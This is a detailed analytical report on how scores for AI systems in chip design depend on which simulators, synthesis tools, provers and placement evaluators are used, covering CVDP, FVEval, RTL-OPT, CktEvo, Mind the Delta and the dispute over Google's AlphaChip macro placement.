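The June 2026 release might eventually reduce the dependence on Xcelium because it moves to version 2 of cocotb, the Python library that CVDP's tests use to control a simulator. Si2 expects this to "help unlock more supported simulators", both open and commercial, but does not say in its announcement whether the three verification categories can now run on anything else. Someone would still have to show that another simulator runs the same testbenches and produces the same results. Until the maintainers announce that, the safest assumption is that outsiders need Xcelium.

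The 100 new problems come from more than 40 open-source projects and include larger designs with deliberately placed bugs. If they all run on open tools and Si2 removed no problems, the share of CVDP problems that need licensed tools would fall from 33% to 29%. The benchmark would then look more open, even though the original 255 licensed problems would be no easier to score.

Si2's LBC-bench leaderboard could make partial results easier to recognise. According to Berke's announcement, users can filter results by category, tag and dataset release, and badges mark open-source submissions and independently verified results. Filtering by release helps separate results from different versions of the dataset. The open-source badge seems to describe the submitted AI, not the tools that scored it, and Berke mentions no label for scores that leave out licensed tasks.

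Filtering by category would solve this only if the categories were narrow enough. Berke describes broad groups, such as code generation with limited context and with heavier context. If these match CVDP's single-turn and agentic sets, each group mixes open and licensed problems, and readers would need separate scores for cid12 to cid14 to tell whether a submission had attempted them. It would be simpler for every entry to report the number of tasks attempted and a second score that counts unattempted tasks as failures.

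Si2's *LLM Benchmarking Coalition* page lists Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens as members of the group behind the leaderboard, along with chip companies and universities. Pinckney chairs the group. Cadence's membership should make it easier to ask for permission to score the Xcelium tasks on behalf of people who have no licence. But some members have products at stake. The vice chair, Ramesh Narayanaswamy, leads development of AI agents for chip design and verification at Synopsys.

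### Benchmarks that need a commercial prover

Formal verification depends even more on licensed tools. A formal tool, or prover, tries to prove mathematically that a statement holds for every possible sequence of inputs. *FVEval* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether AI models can write such statements and scores the answers with Cadence Jasper.

*FVEval* has three parts. In one, the AI must write 79 assertions that match those of human experts. In another, it turns 300 computer-generated descriptions into assertions. In the last, it receives 192 circuit designs and must decide what is worth proving. In the parts with a reference answer, Jasper checks the syntax, and a custom function then tries to prove that the AI's assertion is logically equivalent to the reference.

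In one task from the benchmark, GPT-4o had to write an assertion that after data enters a queue, the queue eventually releases it. Its version ignored a release in the same clock cycle, and it used a weak form of "eventually" that a queue could satisfy by holding the data forever. Jasper could prove that the reference assertion implies GPT-4o's but not the reverse, so the answer got partial credit. That score is logically consistent, but generous for an assertion that would miss the fault it was meant to catch.

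Researchers without Jasper might fall back on BLEU, a free measure of how many short sequences of words two texts share. Kang and colleagues found almost no relation between BLEU and correctness, with correlations of 0.06 and 0.09. On the human-written set, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest BLEU score, 0.525, although only 20% of its assertions were fully correct. GPT-4o scored lower, at 0.503, but got 46% right.

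Later work has continued to use JasperGold. *SANGAM* (2025), which generates assertions by searching through and refining many candidates, used the prover to check its output and found 152 correct assertions. For a timer circuit, it reports 46 correct assertions, compared with 11 for an earlier system.

### Scoring with open tools

*Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system that repairs faulty circuits with open tools, namely Yosys, the prover front end SymbiYosys, and Z3, a solver for logical constraints. It uses bounded model checking, which examines every possible input sequence up to a fixed number of clock cycles. Another technique, k-induction, can sometimes extend the result to sequences of any length. The paper cites the cost and restrictive licences of commercial provers as the reason for choosing open ones. The same tools might be able to score *FVEval*,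 but someone would first have to rebuild the function that compares two assertions and check that it agrees with Jasper's.

*GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) is a complete benchmark that runs on open tools. It has 60 design tasks and 8 tasks in which an AI agent improves an existing circuit. Icarus and Verilator check the code, SymbiYosys checks formal properties where a task has them, and Yosys and the timing program OpenSTA measure the resulting hardware. But the tasks involve producing circuits, not tests, so *GateTruth* can replace only the part of CVDP that was already open.

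Its method for checking tests, mutation testing, comes closer to filling the gap. A program introduces small faults into a correct design and counts how many the tests catch. For the adder, it might change "plus one" to "minus one". If the tests still pass, they aren't checking much. Bhadra applied this to RTLLM, the set of chip-design tasks mentioned earlier, and could audit 46 of its 50 designs. For 72% of those, the tests caught fewer than 95% of the faults, and for three designs they caught none.

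Bhadra used the method to judge tests written for benchmarks, but the same method could also score tests written by an AI. An evaluator would run the AI's testbench on the correct circuit, which it should accept, and then on the faulty versions, which it should reject. This would work with an open simulator as long as the testbench used only features that the simulator supports. It would not perfectly replace CVDP's checks, because some changes leave a circuit's behaviour the same. No test can catch those changes, so someone has to identify and exclude them correctly. Bhadra first counted all 60 of its suite's sets of tests as meeting the 95% standard, then corrected the count to 46, partly because of faulty exclusions.

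Bhadra could not audit CVDP in the same way. Mutation testing starts from a correct design, and CVDP's public release leaves out the reference solutions so that AI developers can't train on them. An outsider with an Xcelium licence would still lack the reference solutions.

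## When two tools score the same chip design differently

Outsiders cannot score CVDP's verification problems without a licence. For many other chip-design tasks, a researcher can measure the same circuit with the free, open synthesis tool Yosys or with a licensed one, most often Synopsys Design Compiler. Several research teams have run both and found that the tools often disagree on which circuits are better, so an outsider who can use only Yosys may reach different conclusions from a researcher with a licence.

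### Why synthesis tools disagree

A synthesis tool translates code into gates and looks for a smaller or faster set of gates that behaves the same way. Tools differ in how many simplifications they can make and how thoroughly they search for them, so the same Verilog can produce different circuits.

*A New Benchmark for the Appropriate Evaluation of RTL Code Optimization* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a circuit that takes two numbers, a and b, and outputs their sum, s1, and twice their sum, s2. A concise version of the code computes s2 as `s1 * 2`. A wasteful version adds 0 to s1, separately multiplies s1 by 1, and then adds the two results. If a is 3 and b is 4, the concise code computes s2 as 7 × 2 = 14, and the wasteful code computes it as (7 + 0) + (7 × 1) = 14.

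Doubling a binary number needs no gates, because it only shifts every bit one place to the left, which wires can do. The concise version therefore needs a single adder. The wasteful version, built as written, needs three adders and a multiplier. A synthesis tool can drop the addition of 0 and the multiplication by 1, which leaves s1 + s1. If it also replaces s1 + s1 with a shift, only the original adder remains.

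Design Compiler evidently made all of these simplifications, since it produced a circuit with 106 cells (gates from the library) and an area of 94.7 square micrometres from both versions. A tool that missed the last step would keep an extra adder. With that tool, an AI that rewrote the wasteful code as the concise code would appear to have saved area, but a company using Design Compiler would gain nothing from the change.

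Some inefficiencies remain even with a strong tool. Another of Lu and colleagues' circuits takes a four-bit number and outputs 10 plus three times that number. When an engineer replaced the arithmetic with a list of the 16 possible answers, the circuit area reported by Design Compiler fell from 56.39 to 49.74 square micrometres, or about 12%. That run used the tool's ordinary mode and a target clock period of 0.1 nanoseconds, which was too short for the circuit to meet. In the tool's strongest mode, with a relaxed period of 1 nanosecond, the same change saved only about 3%. A Design Compiler score therefore means little unless the mode and clock period are reported with it.

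### Improvements that disappear

Lu and colleagues checked an earlier benchmark, released in 2024 with an AI system called RTLRewriter. Each task pairs an inefficient circuit, which the AI must improve, with a version that a human has already improved. They were able to synthesise 43 of the 54 pairs and counted how often the human version was actually better.

| Tool and mode (1 ns clock for Design Compiler) | Better | Same | Worse | Mixed |
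|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yosys | 24 | 13 | 6 | Not counted |
| Design Compiler, ordinary mode | 16 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Design Compiler, strongest mode | 13 | 21 | 8 | 1 |

"Mixed" means that one measure improved while another got worse. This could not happen with Yosys, because the researchers compared only the number of cells. The difference in measures probably explains little of the fall from 24 to 13, since Design Compiler's strongest mode gave only one mixed result. The larger change is in the "same" column, where that mode made the two versions equally good in almost half of the pairs.

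The tools can also give opposite results on whether a change improves a design. For one circuit in the benchmark, the human version was 56% smaller than the original under Yosys (758 square micrometres against 1,720) but slightly larger in Design Compiler's strongest mode (835 against 831). RTLRewriter's AI version was 38% smaller than the original under Yosys and 13% larger under Design Compiler.

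A comparison between two AIs can also change. Under Yosys, RTLRewriter improved 8 of 12 circuits and GPT-4 improved 6 of 13. In Design Compiler's strongest mode, each improved only 3. Stricter counting explains part of this drop, because 6 of RTLRewriter's results and 4 of GPT-4's were mixed. But a reader who saw only the Yosys counts would think RTLRewriter had a clear lead.

### What better tasks can fix

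Lu and colleagues responded with a benchmark called RTL-OPT. Hardware engineers wrote its 36 pairs of designs and tried to include inefficiencies that a strong synthesis tool would not remove on its own. According to the paper's summary, the human-optimized version is better in 33 pairs under Yosys and in 35 under Design Compiler's strongest mode. By those counts, careful task design removes nearly all of the disagreement between the tools.

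The results in the appendix support a weaker claim. Under Design Compiler's strongest mode, the two versions of a multiplier get identical results, and in three other pairs one version has lower area but higher power. That leaves at most 32 clear improvements out of 36, which is still far better than 13 out of 43, so the new tasks did help. Yosys used fewer cells for the human version in 24 pairs, the same number in 3 and more in 7, and results are missing for the other 2. But in five of the seven pairs where Yosys used more cells for the human version, Design Compiler gave that version lower area and power.

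The most striking of these is a large multiplexer, a circuit that selects one of several inputs. The human version was 34% larger than the original under Yosys, 1% smaller in Design Compiler's strongest mode with the relaxed clock, and 35% smaller in its ordinary mode with the 0.1-nanosecond clock. All three comparisons used the same code and cell library.

Yosys also understates the average saving on RTL-OPT. The human versions cut average area by about 22% under Design Compiler and 10% under Yosys. (Lu and colleagues report 27.64% and 11.25% because they divide the saving by the smaller, improved area.) The 22% figure is from Design Compiler's ordinary mode with the very fast clock. In the strongest mode with the relaxed clock, the appendix gives a cut of about 15% on the 34 pairs that Yosys also completed, still larger than the 10% under Yosys.

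Yosys showed human improvements more often than Design Compiler did on RTLRewriter's tasks, but it showed a smaller average improvement on RTL-OPT. An evaluator therefore can't correct a score from an open tool by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

The choice of tool can change which version of a circuit an AI has to improve. In *POET*, Ping, Li and colleagues (2026) used an AI to reduce the power of 40 RTL-OPT circuits and measured the results only with open tools. They started from whichever version of each pair drew more power. For a 16-bit comparator, that version had an area of 104.80 square micrometres. Lu and colleagues' Yosys results were 62.24 for the inefficient version and 105.1 for the improved one, so Ping and colleagues seem to have started from the version that the benchmark's engineers considered better. They report a 65% reduction in area, to 36.71 square micrometres.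 Measured from the other version, the reduction would be about 41%.

### When the tool guides the AI

So far the code was fixed and only the tool changed. But many AI systems use the tool's reports to decide what to change next, so a weak tool can affect the search for a better design as well as the final score.

In *CktEvo*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of system on 11 open-source hardware projects of about 600 to 12,000 lines of Verilog each. In each round, an AI reads the synthesis and timing reports and edits the parts of the code that take up the most area or slow the circuit down. The system keeps an edit only if a checking program proves that the new code is equivalent to the original. It tries to reduce area multiplied by delay, and each search stops after 50 rounds or four hours.

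DeepSeek-v3 cut the product of area and delay by an average of 10.50% with Yosys in the loop, but by 1.77% with Design Compiler in its strongest mode. One audio circuit accounts for more than half of the smaller gain, and the other ten projects averaged about 0.8%. On a hardware security module, the reduction was 38% with Yosys and 3% with Design Compiler.

The CktEvo paper by Shi and colleagues explains the gap much as the adder example does. The AI often made sensible changes, but Design Compiler reduced the old and new code to the same gates.

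The researchers ran the search again with Design Compiler, so the AI read different reports and may have made different changes. The comparison therefore doesn't quite measure how the two tools score the same edits. In the edits, the researchers found that the AI had tried equivalent ways of writing the same logic and kept those that the synthesis tool handled well. An AI guided by Yosys may therefore become good at working around Yosys' weaknesses. Measuring the final designs from both searches with both tools would separate this effect from the difference in scoring.

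Before the AI changed anything, average area was already four times larger under Yosys than under Design Compiler, and average delay was almost three times longer. One network controller had a delay of 85.79 nanoseconds under Yosys and 3.27 under Design Compiler. Some of this gap may come from the setup, because Design Compiler ran with all its high-effort options, including retiming, which moves storage elements within a circuit to even out delays. A better-tuned Yosys setup might have left the AI less to improve.

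Even the 10.50% result depends on a licensed tool, because the researchers used Synopsys Formality to check that each edit preserved the circuit's behaviour. Without a Formality licence, an outsider could measure the finished designs with Yosys but couldn't repeat the search with the same checker.

### Choosing the best of several designs

A free tool that estimates area inaccurately may still be useful to an evaluator if it can identify, for example, the best of eight versions of a circuit written by an AI.

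In November 2026, Cai, Li and colleagues tested this in *Mind the Delta* using 43 "families", each with an existing circuit and six to eight variants. Coding agents using GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the 330 variants, all of which passed functional tests. The circuits range from about 900 cells to 3.3 million. The winner in each family was the smallest variant that met its target clock speed after full synthesis in Design Compiler's strongest mode.

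| How the variant was chosen | Winner chosen, all 43 families | Winner chosen, 12 large families | Average extra area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yosys and the timing tool OpenSTA | 58% | 17% | 2.85% |
| Design Compiler, medium effort | 77% | 50% | 1.14% |
| Design Compiler, module boundaries kept | 77% | 25% | 0.01% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, without full synthesis | 63% | 50% | 8.31% |

The open flow identified the winner in 23 of the 31 small and medium families but in only 2 of the 12 large ones. On four large processors, Yosys hit an eight-hour time limit, and Cai and colleagues count a family without a result as a miss. Leaving out all four would raise the score on large circuits only to 2 out of 8.

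The last column shows regret, which is how much larger the chosen variant's area is than the winner's. The average covers only choices that met the clock target, including correct ones, which have zero regret. When the open flow chose wrongly, the median regret was 11.2%, enough to matter to a chip company.

Regret, meaning how much larger the chosen variant is than the smallest one, is often more informative than the number of winners missed. Design Compiler missed 23% of the winners when it had to keep the boundaries between modules, but the variants it chose were nearly as small as the best. Claude chose the winner slightly more often than the open flow, but its wrong choices had much higher regret.

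The open flow didn't save much time either. In the families with complete timings, it was only 1.06 times as fast as full commercial synthesis of every variant. When Cai and colleagues used it to shortlist variants and then synthesised those in full, average regret fell to 0.04%, but the process took about twice as long as synthesising everything. The main reason to choose the open flow is therefore that it needs no licence.

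These results may seem odd because the same study also found that, within a typical family, the less compute-intensive synthesis methods ranked the variants in nearly the same order as full synthesis. The median rank correlation, measured by Kendall's tau, was between 0.93 and 1.00. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of variant pairs that both methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

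Eight variants make 28 pairs. Suppose a cheap tool swaps the best two variants and gets every other pair right. Its correlation is 27/28 − 1/28, or about 0.93, but it ranks the wrong variant first. The best two variants are often close, differing by less than 2% in 16 of the 43 families. A median also hides the families in which a tool did worst.

Cai and colleagues' solution, DIFFSCOPE, still uses the commercial tool. It starts full synthesis of the variants, compares each run's progress with that of the original circuit, and stops runs that seem unable to produce the best variant. It chose the best variant in all 43 families and cut the total work by 44.9%. This could save a licence holder many hours, but it doesn't help anyone without a licence.

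Their test also leaves out the problem in the adder example, because they rejected families whose variants all came out identical under full synthesis. The 58% figure therefore doesn't show how often Yosys would score one variant better when Design Compiler scores them all the same. It also measures agreement with Design Compiler on area, using one cell library, not agreement with manufactured chips.

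### Code that the open tool cannot read

Sometimes the open tool gives no score. In *ForgeEDA*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) assembled a dataset of 1,189 hardware projects and ran 20 circuits through both Yosys and Design Compiler. Yosys failed on four of them because of limits in its parser, the part that reads Verilog.

Like Icarus, Yosys could therefore cause a benchmark to mark a correct answer wrong. This could lower some models' scores more than others, since some may use newer or less common language features more often. An evaluator should report code that the tool couldn't read separately from code that was wrong. A licence holder could then check whether a commercial tool accepts the unread code.

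On the other 16 circuits, Yosys produced on average 1.77 times the area and 1.20 times the delay that Design Compiler did. One arithmetic circuit was 26 times larger under Yosys, and without it the average area ratio falls to about 1.5. Yosys gave the smaller area for two circuits and the shorter delay for nine.

CktEvo used the same two synthesis tools, Yosys and Design Compiler, and the same 130-nanometre manufacturing process as ForgeEDA, but its starting areas differed between the tools by a factor of four. Its different circuits and settings gave a very different gap from ForgeEDA's, so a researcher can't convert Yosys areas into Design Compiler areas by multiplying by a constant.

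### Which published results can be compared

Most readers will meet these tools through papers that use only one of them. Four more examples show how much the combinations vary. *Alpha-RTL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps training a small language model while it works on each circuit. *ARES* (Cuyckens, Jivanescu and colleagues, for a conference in January 2027) lets a model reason for longer when it stops making progress. *HYPERHEURIST* (Ahir, Bhat and Doboli, 2026) searches for code that passes simulation before it tries to make the circuit more efficient. *FormalRTL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has AI agents turn a C program into hardware code and then check that the two match.

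Tools and libraries marked with an asterisk need a licence or a vendor's permission. A blank cell means no tool is identified here, though the team may have used one.

| Paper | Simulator | Synthesis tool | Equivalence checker | Cell library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, RTL-OPT | VCS* | Design Compiler*, Yosys | Formality* | Nangate 45 nm |
| Shi and colleagues, CktEvo | | Yosys, Design Compiler* | Formality* | SkyWater 130 nm |
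| Cai and colleagues | | Design Compiler*, Yosys | | Nangate 45 nm |
| Shi and colleagues, ForgeEDA | | Design Compiler*, Yosys | | SkyWater 130 nm |
| Cuyckens and colleagues | | Design Compiler* | JasperGold* | Nangate 45 nm |
| Ping and colleagues | Icarus | Yosys | Yosys | Nangate 45 nm |
| Zhou and colleagues | Icarus | Yosys | | Nangate 45 nm, SkyWater 130 nm |
| Susan and colleagues | | Genus* | Yosys | 65 nm* |
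| Ahir and colleagues | VCS* | Design Compiler* | | |
| Li and colleagues | | | hw-cbmc | |

Among the AI systems, those from Ping and colleagues and from Zhou and colleagues have the most similar tool setups. Both teams use Icarus, Yosys, OpenSTA and the Nangate library, so their measurements should be on nearly the same scale if the versions and settings match. But Ping's team worked on RTL-OPT and Zhou's mainly on RTLLM, so their published averages don't show which system is better. Either team could find out by running its system on the other's tasks, without buying a licence.

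The results from Lu and colleagues and from Ping and colleagues are harder to compare. They share a benchmark and a cell library, but they use different synthesis tools and measures of success, and sometimes different starting versions of a circuit. DeepSeek R1 improved an average of 14.8 of RTL-OPT's 36 circuits over five runs scored with Design Compiler. Under open tools, POET achieved or tied for the lowest power of any method tested on all 40 of its circuits.

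Using the same commercial tool doesn't make area results comparable either. Lu and colleagues, Cai and colleagues, and Cuyckens and colleagues all use Design Compiler with the Nangate library. But Lu and colleagues fix the clock period in advance, while Cuyckens and colleagues first find the shortest period each design can achieve and then measure its area at that speed. The same Verilog could therefore have a different area in each study.

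The cleanest comparisons come from teams that rerun their rivals' systems. Cuyckens and colleagues ran ARES and two rival systems, Dr. RTL and REvolution, three times each on the same controller circuit with the same tools. They scored each result by multiplying area, power and delay, with the original circuit set to 1. On average, ARES reduced the score to 0.731, Dr. RTL to 0.771 and REvolution to 0.977. Differences in tools can't explain these gaps, but the test covered only one circuit, and the team had to adapt REvolution for the task.

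Zhou and colleagues instead took the scores for competing systems from another paper and used the same tools and library as that paper. Across 44 RTLLM tasks, their system averaged 0.349 on a similar product, compared with 0.739 for REvolution. They divide each result by that of a reference circuit, which would cancel any error that made both circuits look larger by the same factor. But the factor can differ between circuits. For the multiplexer in RTL-OPT, the ratio between the two versions was 1.34 under Yosys and 0.99 under Design Compiler. The risk is smaller here because both sets of scores come from open tools, but the systems also used different language models.

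Equivalence checkers should cause fewer conflicts than synthesis tools, because two correct checkers can't reach opposite answers about whether two circuits behave identically. One may still run out of time on a problem that the other can solve. Susan and colleagues count a timeout as a failure, so a stronger checker could raise an AI's pass rate for the same code. Li and colleagues use an academic checker, hw-cbmc, for work that companies usually do with Synopsys or Cadence products.

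### Realistic scores or checkable scores

The argument for commercial scoring is that companies build chips from the output of commercial tools. Cai and colleagues even write that "only commercial QoR [quality of results] decides which variant is better." Cuyckens and colleagues chose Design Compiler so that their AI would not get credit for changes a commercial tool makes by itself. The vanished improvements in RTLRewriter's benchmark and the small gains in CktEvo support both groups. A Yosys result alone is weak evidence for a developer's claim that an AI saves area in real chip projects.

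However, commercial scoring can be less realistic than it sounds. Half of the Design Compiler studies in the table use the Nangate library, which is based on FreePDK45, so they apply an industry tool to a process that no factory runs. Cuyckens and colleagues chose Nangate to keep a foundry's confidential data from reaching the language model.

Synthesis results are also estimates made before layout, when another program places and connects the cells. Susan and colleagues used Cadence Innovus to lay out their PID controller. Before layout, Claude's version had 5.8 times as many cells as the reference. Afterwards it had 3.6 times as many, because the reference grew from 1,176 cells to 1,902 while Claude's stayed at 6,794. The difference was therefore smaller than synthesis had indicated. The dispute over Google's chip placement method also concerns how well an early measure predicts the final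 layout.

Anyone can check the results of open scoring. For example, the summary and appendix give conflicting counts for RTL-OPT, but Lu and colleagues released their circuits, scripts and reports, so anyone can run Yosys on the 36 pairs and find out which count is right. Only a licence holder can do the same for the Design Compiler results, and the licence may restrict what that person can publish about the comparison.

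Open tools have faults too, but researchers can trace them, as with OpenRCX. Zhou and colleagues disclose that OpenSTA gives a delay of zero for a few RTLLM circuits, so the combined score for those circuits doesn't reflect speed. Anyone can rerun those circuits and test a correction.

A repeatable score from open-source tools is a reasonable starting point for testing whether one model writes better Verilog than another, especially on small circuits. A claim about industrial savings also needs a run with a commercial tool. In both cases, the AI's code is the most useful thing a team can publish, along with the clock target, cell library, tool versions and scripts. Readers with a licence can then score the same designs again, and those without one can at least check whether Yosys gives a similar result.

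## The dispute over Google's chip placement method

After synthesis, another program places each gate and memory on the chip. In 2021, researchers at Google reported that an AI could do part of this work at least as well as human engineers. Outsiders have been trying to check the claim ever since. Vendors' licences have made that harder for both sides, and so have Google's decisions about what to keep private.

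### Placing the large components

Engineers divide a big chip into blocks and lay out each one separately. A block may contain millions of standard cells (small gates from the library) and a few hundred macros (large ready-made components such as memories). Macro placement means choosing where the macros go. Poor placement makes wires longer, which slows signals and uses more power.

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) treats placement as a game that an AI agent learns through reinforcement learning. The agent puts macros on a grid one at a time, starting with the largest. A simpler program then spreads clusters of standard cells around them. The agent gets a score for the finished layout and adjusts its strategy to score higher next time.

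The researchers regarded the output of a commercial EDA tool as the true score. But engineers can wait up to 72 hours for such a tool to evaluate one layout, and the agent needs tens of thousands of examples. The researchers therefore trained it on a proxy that a computer can work out almost instantly:

proxy cost = wirelength + γ × density + λ × congestion

A lower cost is better. To estimate the wire needed for one connection, the program draws the smallest rectangle around all the points being connected, then adds its width and height. For points at (0, 0), (1, 2) and (3, 4), that gives 3 + 4 = 7. Density measures how full the most crowded grid squares are, and congestion measures how heavily wires use the busiest ones. The weights γ and λ set how much density and congestion count. The formula does not measure whether signals arrive on time.

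During pre-training, the agent practised for 48 hours on 20 blocks from Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). It then spent up to six hours on each of five TPU blocks it had not seen, and a commercial tool completed and measured the layouts.

Mirhoseini and colleagues describe the results as "superior or comparable" to those of human engineers, but their own figures are mixed. Negative slack measures how late a signal arrives compared with its target. On all five blocks, the latest signal in the agent's layout missed its target by less than the latest signal in the human layout. But the total negative slack across all late signals was lower in the agent's layout on only two blocks, and the wires were shorter on three. On the second block, the agent's layout had a total of 170 nanoseconds, compared with 98 for the human layout.

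### What Google released

Google published code for the method in January 2022 under the name Circuit Training. In September 2024, Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced the release of a pre-trained model and named the method AlphaChip. Google has still not released other parts of the method.

| Material | Can outsiders get it? |
|---|---|
| Code for the learning agent | Yes, since 2022 |
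| Pre-trained model | Yes, since 2024 |
| Programs that calculate the proxy cost and place the standard cells | Only in compiled form, which people can run but not read |
| The 20 TPU blocks used for pre-training | No |
| The five TPU test blocks | No |
| Ariane, an open processor design, laid out for a 7-nanometre process | Yes, but without the timing and layout data needed for final measurements |

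Goldie and Mirhoseini, two of Google's lead researchers, and Dean, its chief scientist, defend the release in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) and call the method "fully open-source". They say that Google compiled the two hidden programs for speed, and that another team at Google reproduced the 2021 results before the release. Google also had to check the code against export controls and remove links to internal systems.

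Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, calls the claim of a full release false. He points out that the code for simulated annealing, an older method that the 2021 paper claimed to beat, is also missing. Both sides agree that outsiders cannot get the TPU blocks. Without them, nobody outside Google can rerun the 2021 paper's five comparisons, whatever software they have licensed.

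### Rebuilding the hidden parts

Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to rebuild what they could of the method. They first had to work out what the compiled programs did by giving them layouts and studying the outputs.

The program that places standard cells turned out to treat the design as a system of springs. Connected components pull on each other, and overlapping ones push each other apart. The program starts with every cluster of cells in the middle of the chip and moves them all a little at a time.

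The proxy cost took longer to match. According to *Our Progress*, TILOS's project diary, the team matched the wirelength part in July 2022 and finished the congestion part on August 25. On Google's Ariane design, the two programs' congestion figures differed by about one part in 100 million. Google engineers had helped by answering questions, so the company was cooperating at least in part.

The exercise uncovered differences between the published method and the public code. Mirhoseini and colleagues reported setting the weights for congestion and density to 0.01 each. The public code used 0.5 for congestion and 1.0 for density, and Google engineers then advised the San Diego team to use 0.5 for both. The paper describes congestion as the average over the busiest 10% of squares, but the code used 5%. TILOS did not consider this difference important.

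The public code also took as input a rough position for every component, generated by a commercial synthesis tool. Cheng and colleagues had not seen this in the 2021 paper and suspected that it gave the AI an advantage. In one experiment, the AI's layouts needed up to 10% less wire with realistic starting positions than with meaningless ones. The Google researchers replied that the agent never receives these positions, which only help to group the standard cells. When they removed the positions for a recent TPU block, the wirelength barely changed.

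The San Diego group later repeated the experiment with newer code and longer training and got similar results with and without the positions, which favours Google on this point.

### Open designs and licensed measurements

The group also needed designs it could share. It chose Ariane (133 macros), the four-core processor BlackParrot (220) and MemPool Group (324). For its 2023 study, it built versions of them with the open NanGate 45-nanometre library and with a confidential 12-nanometre process from GlobalFoundries. The open versions used generated stand-ins for the memories.

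Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023, updated 2025), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, added ASAP7, the open imitation of a 7-nanometre process. They compared several ways of placing the macros:

- AlphaChip, both trained from scratch and starting from Google's pre-trained model.
- Simulated annealing, which repeatedly moves or swaps macros. It sometimes accepts a worse layout early on, so that it does not get stuck, and becomes stricter as it goes. The updated version runs 80 searches at once and periodically replaces the weaker ones with copies of the best eight.
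- RePlAce, an academic program that spreads components out as if they were electric charges.
- CMP, Cadence's commercial macro placer.
- Human experts from IBM Research, ETH Zurich and San Diego.

Cadence's Genus turned each design into logic gates. After each method placed the macros, Cadence's Innovus placed the standard cells, connected the wires and measured the result. Cadence's newer policy let the group publish its scripts for these steps.

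The restrictions still affect how the results are reported. The GlobalFoundries figures appear only as ratios, to protect the foundry's confidential data. For BlackParrot, the group reports that Cadence's placer used 34% less wire than AlphaChip, but not how much wire either used. It gives timing as a fraction of a target clock period that it does not state. Goldie and colleagues complain that even a researcher with access to the process could not compare results directly.

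The updated paper also repeats the footnote stating that the group did not benchmark any EDA tools. This seems inconsistent with a table that compares a Cadence product with five other ways of placing macros and shows that the product's placements usually need the least wire. But the table includes no rival commercial tool, so it isn't the kind of comparison that Cadence's academic terms most clearly forbid.

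Only people with licences for version 21.1 of both Genus and Innovus can repeat the whole process. Everyone else can run AlphaChip and simulated annealing on the open designs and calculate the proxy cost, but can't repeat the final measurements.

The arrangement may also favour Cadence's placer, CMP. Its layout guides the second round of synthesis, so all the methods work with gates that Cadence's tools have already adjusted to that layout. The evaluation then uses Innovus, the Cadence software that includes CMP. This wouldn't affect the comparison between AlphaChip and simulated annealing, but it is a reason to be careful about CMP's lead over both.

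### Two rankings of the same layouts

BlackParrot in the 45-nanometre library shows how much the final measurements can matter. Density and congestion each have a weight of 0.5. The slack columns show how late signals are, so figures closer to zero are better.

| Method | Proxy cost | Routed wire (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | Worst negative slack (picoseconds) | Total negative slack (nanoseconds) |
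|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | −230 | −3,012.8 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | −230 | −1,486.5 |
| Cadence CMP | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | −144 | −356.2 |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 4,822 | −205 | −1,203.4 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | −191 | −868.0 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | −97 | −321.9 |

Simulated annealing has the best proxy cost but the worst total slack, and the human layout is the reverse. Among the 15 possible pairs of the six methods, the layout with the better proxy cost also has the better total slack in only 2.

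The formula explains how this can happen:

- Simulated annealing: 0.054 + 0.5 × 0.711 + 0.5 × 0.936 ≈ 0.878
- Human expert: 0.054 + 0.5 × 1.158 + 0.5 × 1.260 = 1.263

The first number in each sum is the wirelength, which is the same for both layouts. The human layout scores worse only because it is more crowded. But after Innovus wired both layouts, the human one used 10% less wire than simulated annealing's, and its total lateness was about a ninth as large.

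An evaluator who had only the proxy cost would therefore recommend the layout with the worst total timing. An open layout program such as OpenROAD could be used as a second check, but its results might differ from those of Innovus, just as Yosys's results sometimes differ from Design Compiler's.

The ranking also depends on the weights. With the 0.01 weights from the 2021 paper, the same components give about 0.070 for both Cadence's placer and simulated annealing, 0.078 for the human layout and 0.084 for pre-trained AlphaChip, which falls from second place to fifth. This is only a rough check, because the 2021 software may have scaled the components differently.

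A fairer test of the proxy compares many layouts from the same method, because one design is too little evidence and the human experts were not trying to minimise the proxy. Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 of AlphaChip's layouts for Ariane in ASAP7 by proxy cost and by each final measurement, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. The correlation was 0.40 for wirelength but only 0.09 for total slack. Without ties, 0.09 means that the proxy puts about 55% of pairs in the right order, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

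Goldie and colleagues had already objected to a similar test in the 2023 study, noting that most of the correlations were positive, that proxies in machine learning are often weak, and that the test covered only layouts with a low proxy cost on a single 45-nanometre design. The new test uses a different process but still covers only one design and good layouts, which are harder to tell apart. It shows that the proxy is a poor way to pick the fastest chip from several decent layouts, but not that it is useless for getting from a terrible layout to a decent one.

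### The critics' case

Simulated annealing beat pre-trained AlphaChip on proxy cost in six of nine combinations of design and process, and on wirelength in seven. AlphaChip had better total slack in six combinations according to the paper's text, but in five according to the figures in its table. For the two larger designs, Cheng and colleagues judged the human layouts better overall in five of six cases.

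The methods differed much more in how much computing they used. For BlackParrot in the 45-nanometre library, AlphaChip used 21,507 CPU-hours, counting each graphics processor as ten CPUs and excluding Google's pre-training. Simulated annealing used 896 CPU-hours, and Cadence's placer used fewer than 3.

Timing results are also noisy. The group trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on Ariane in ASAP7, and the total lateness ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Even three runs with the same random seed gave 164, 228 and 355 nanoseconds. A small difference in slack between single runs of two methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better, though chance is less likely to explain a ninefold difference like the one on BlackParrot.

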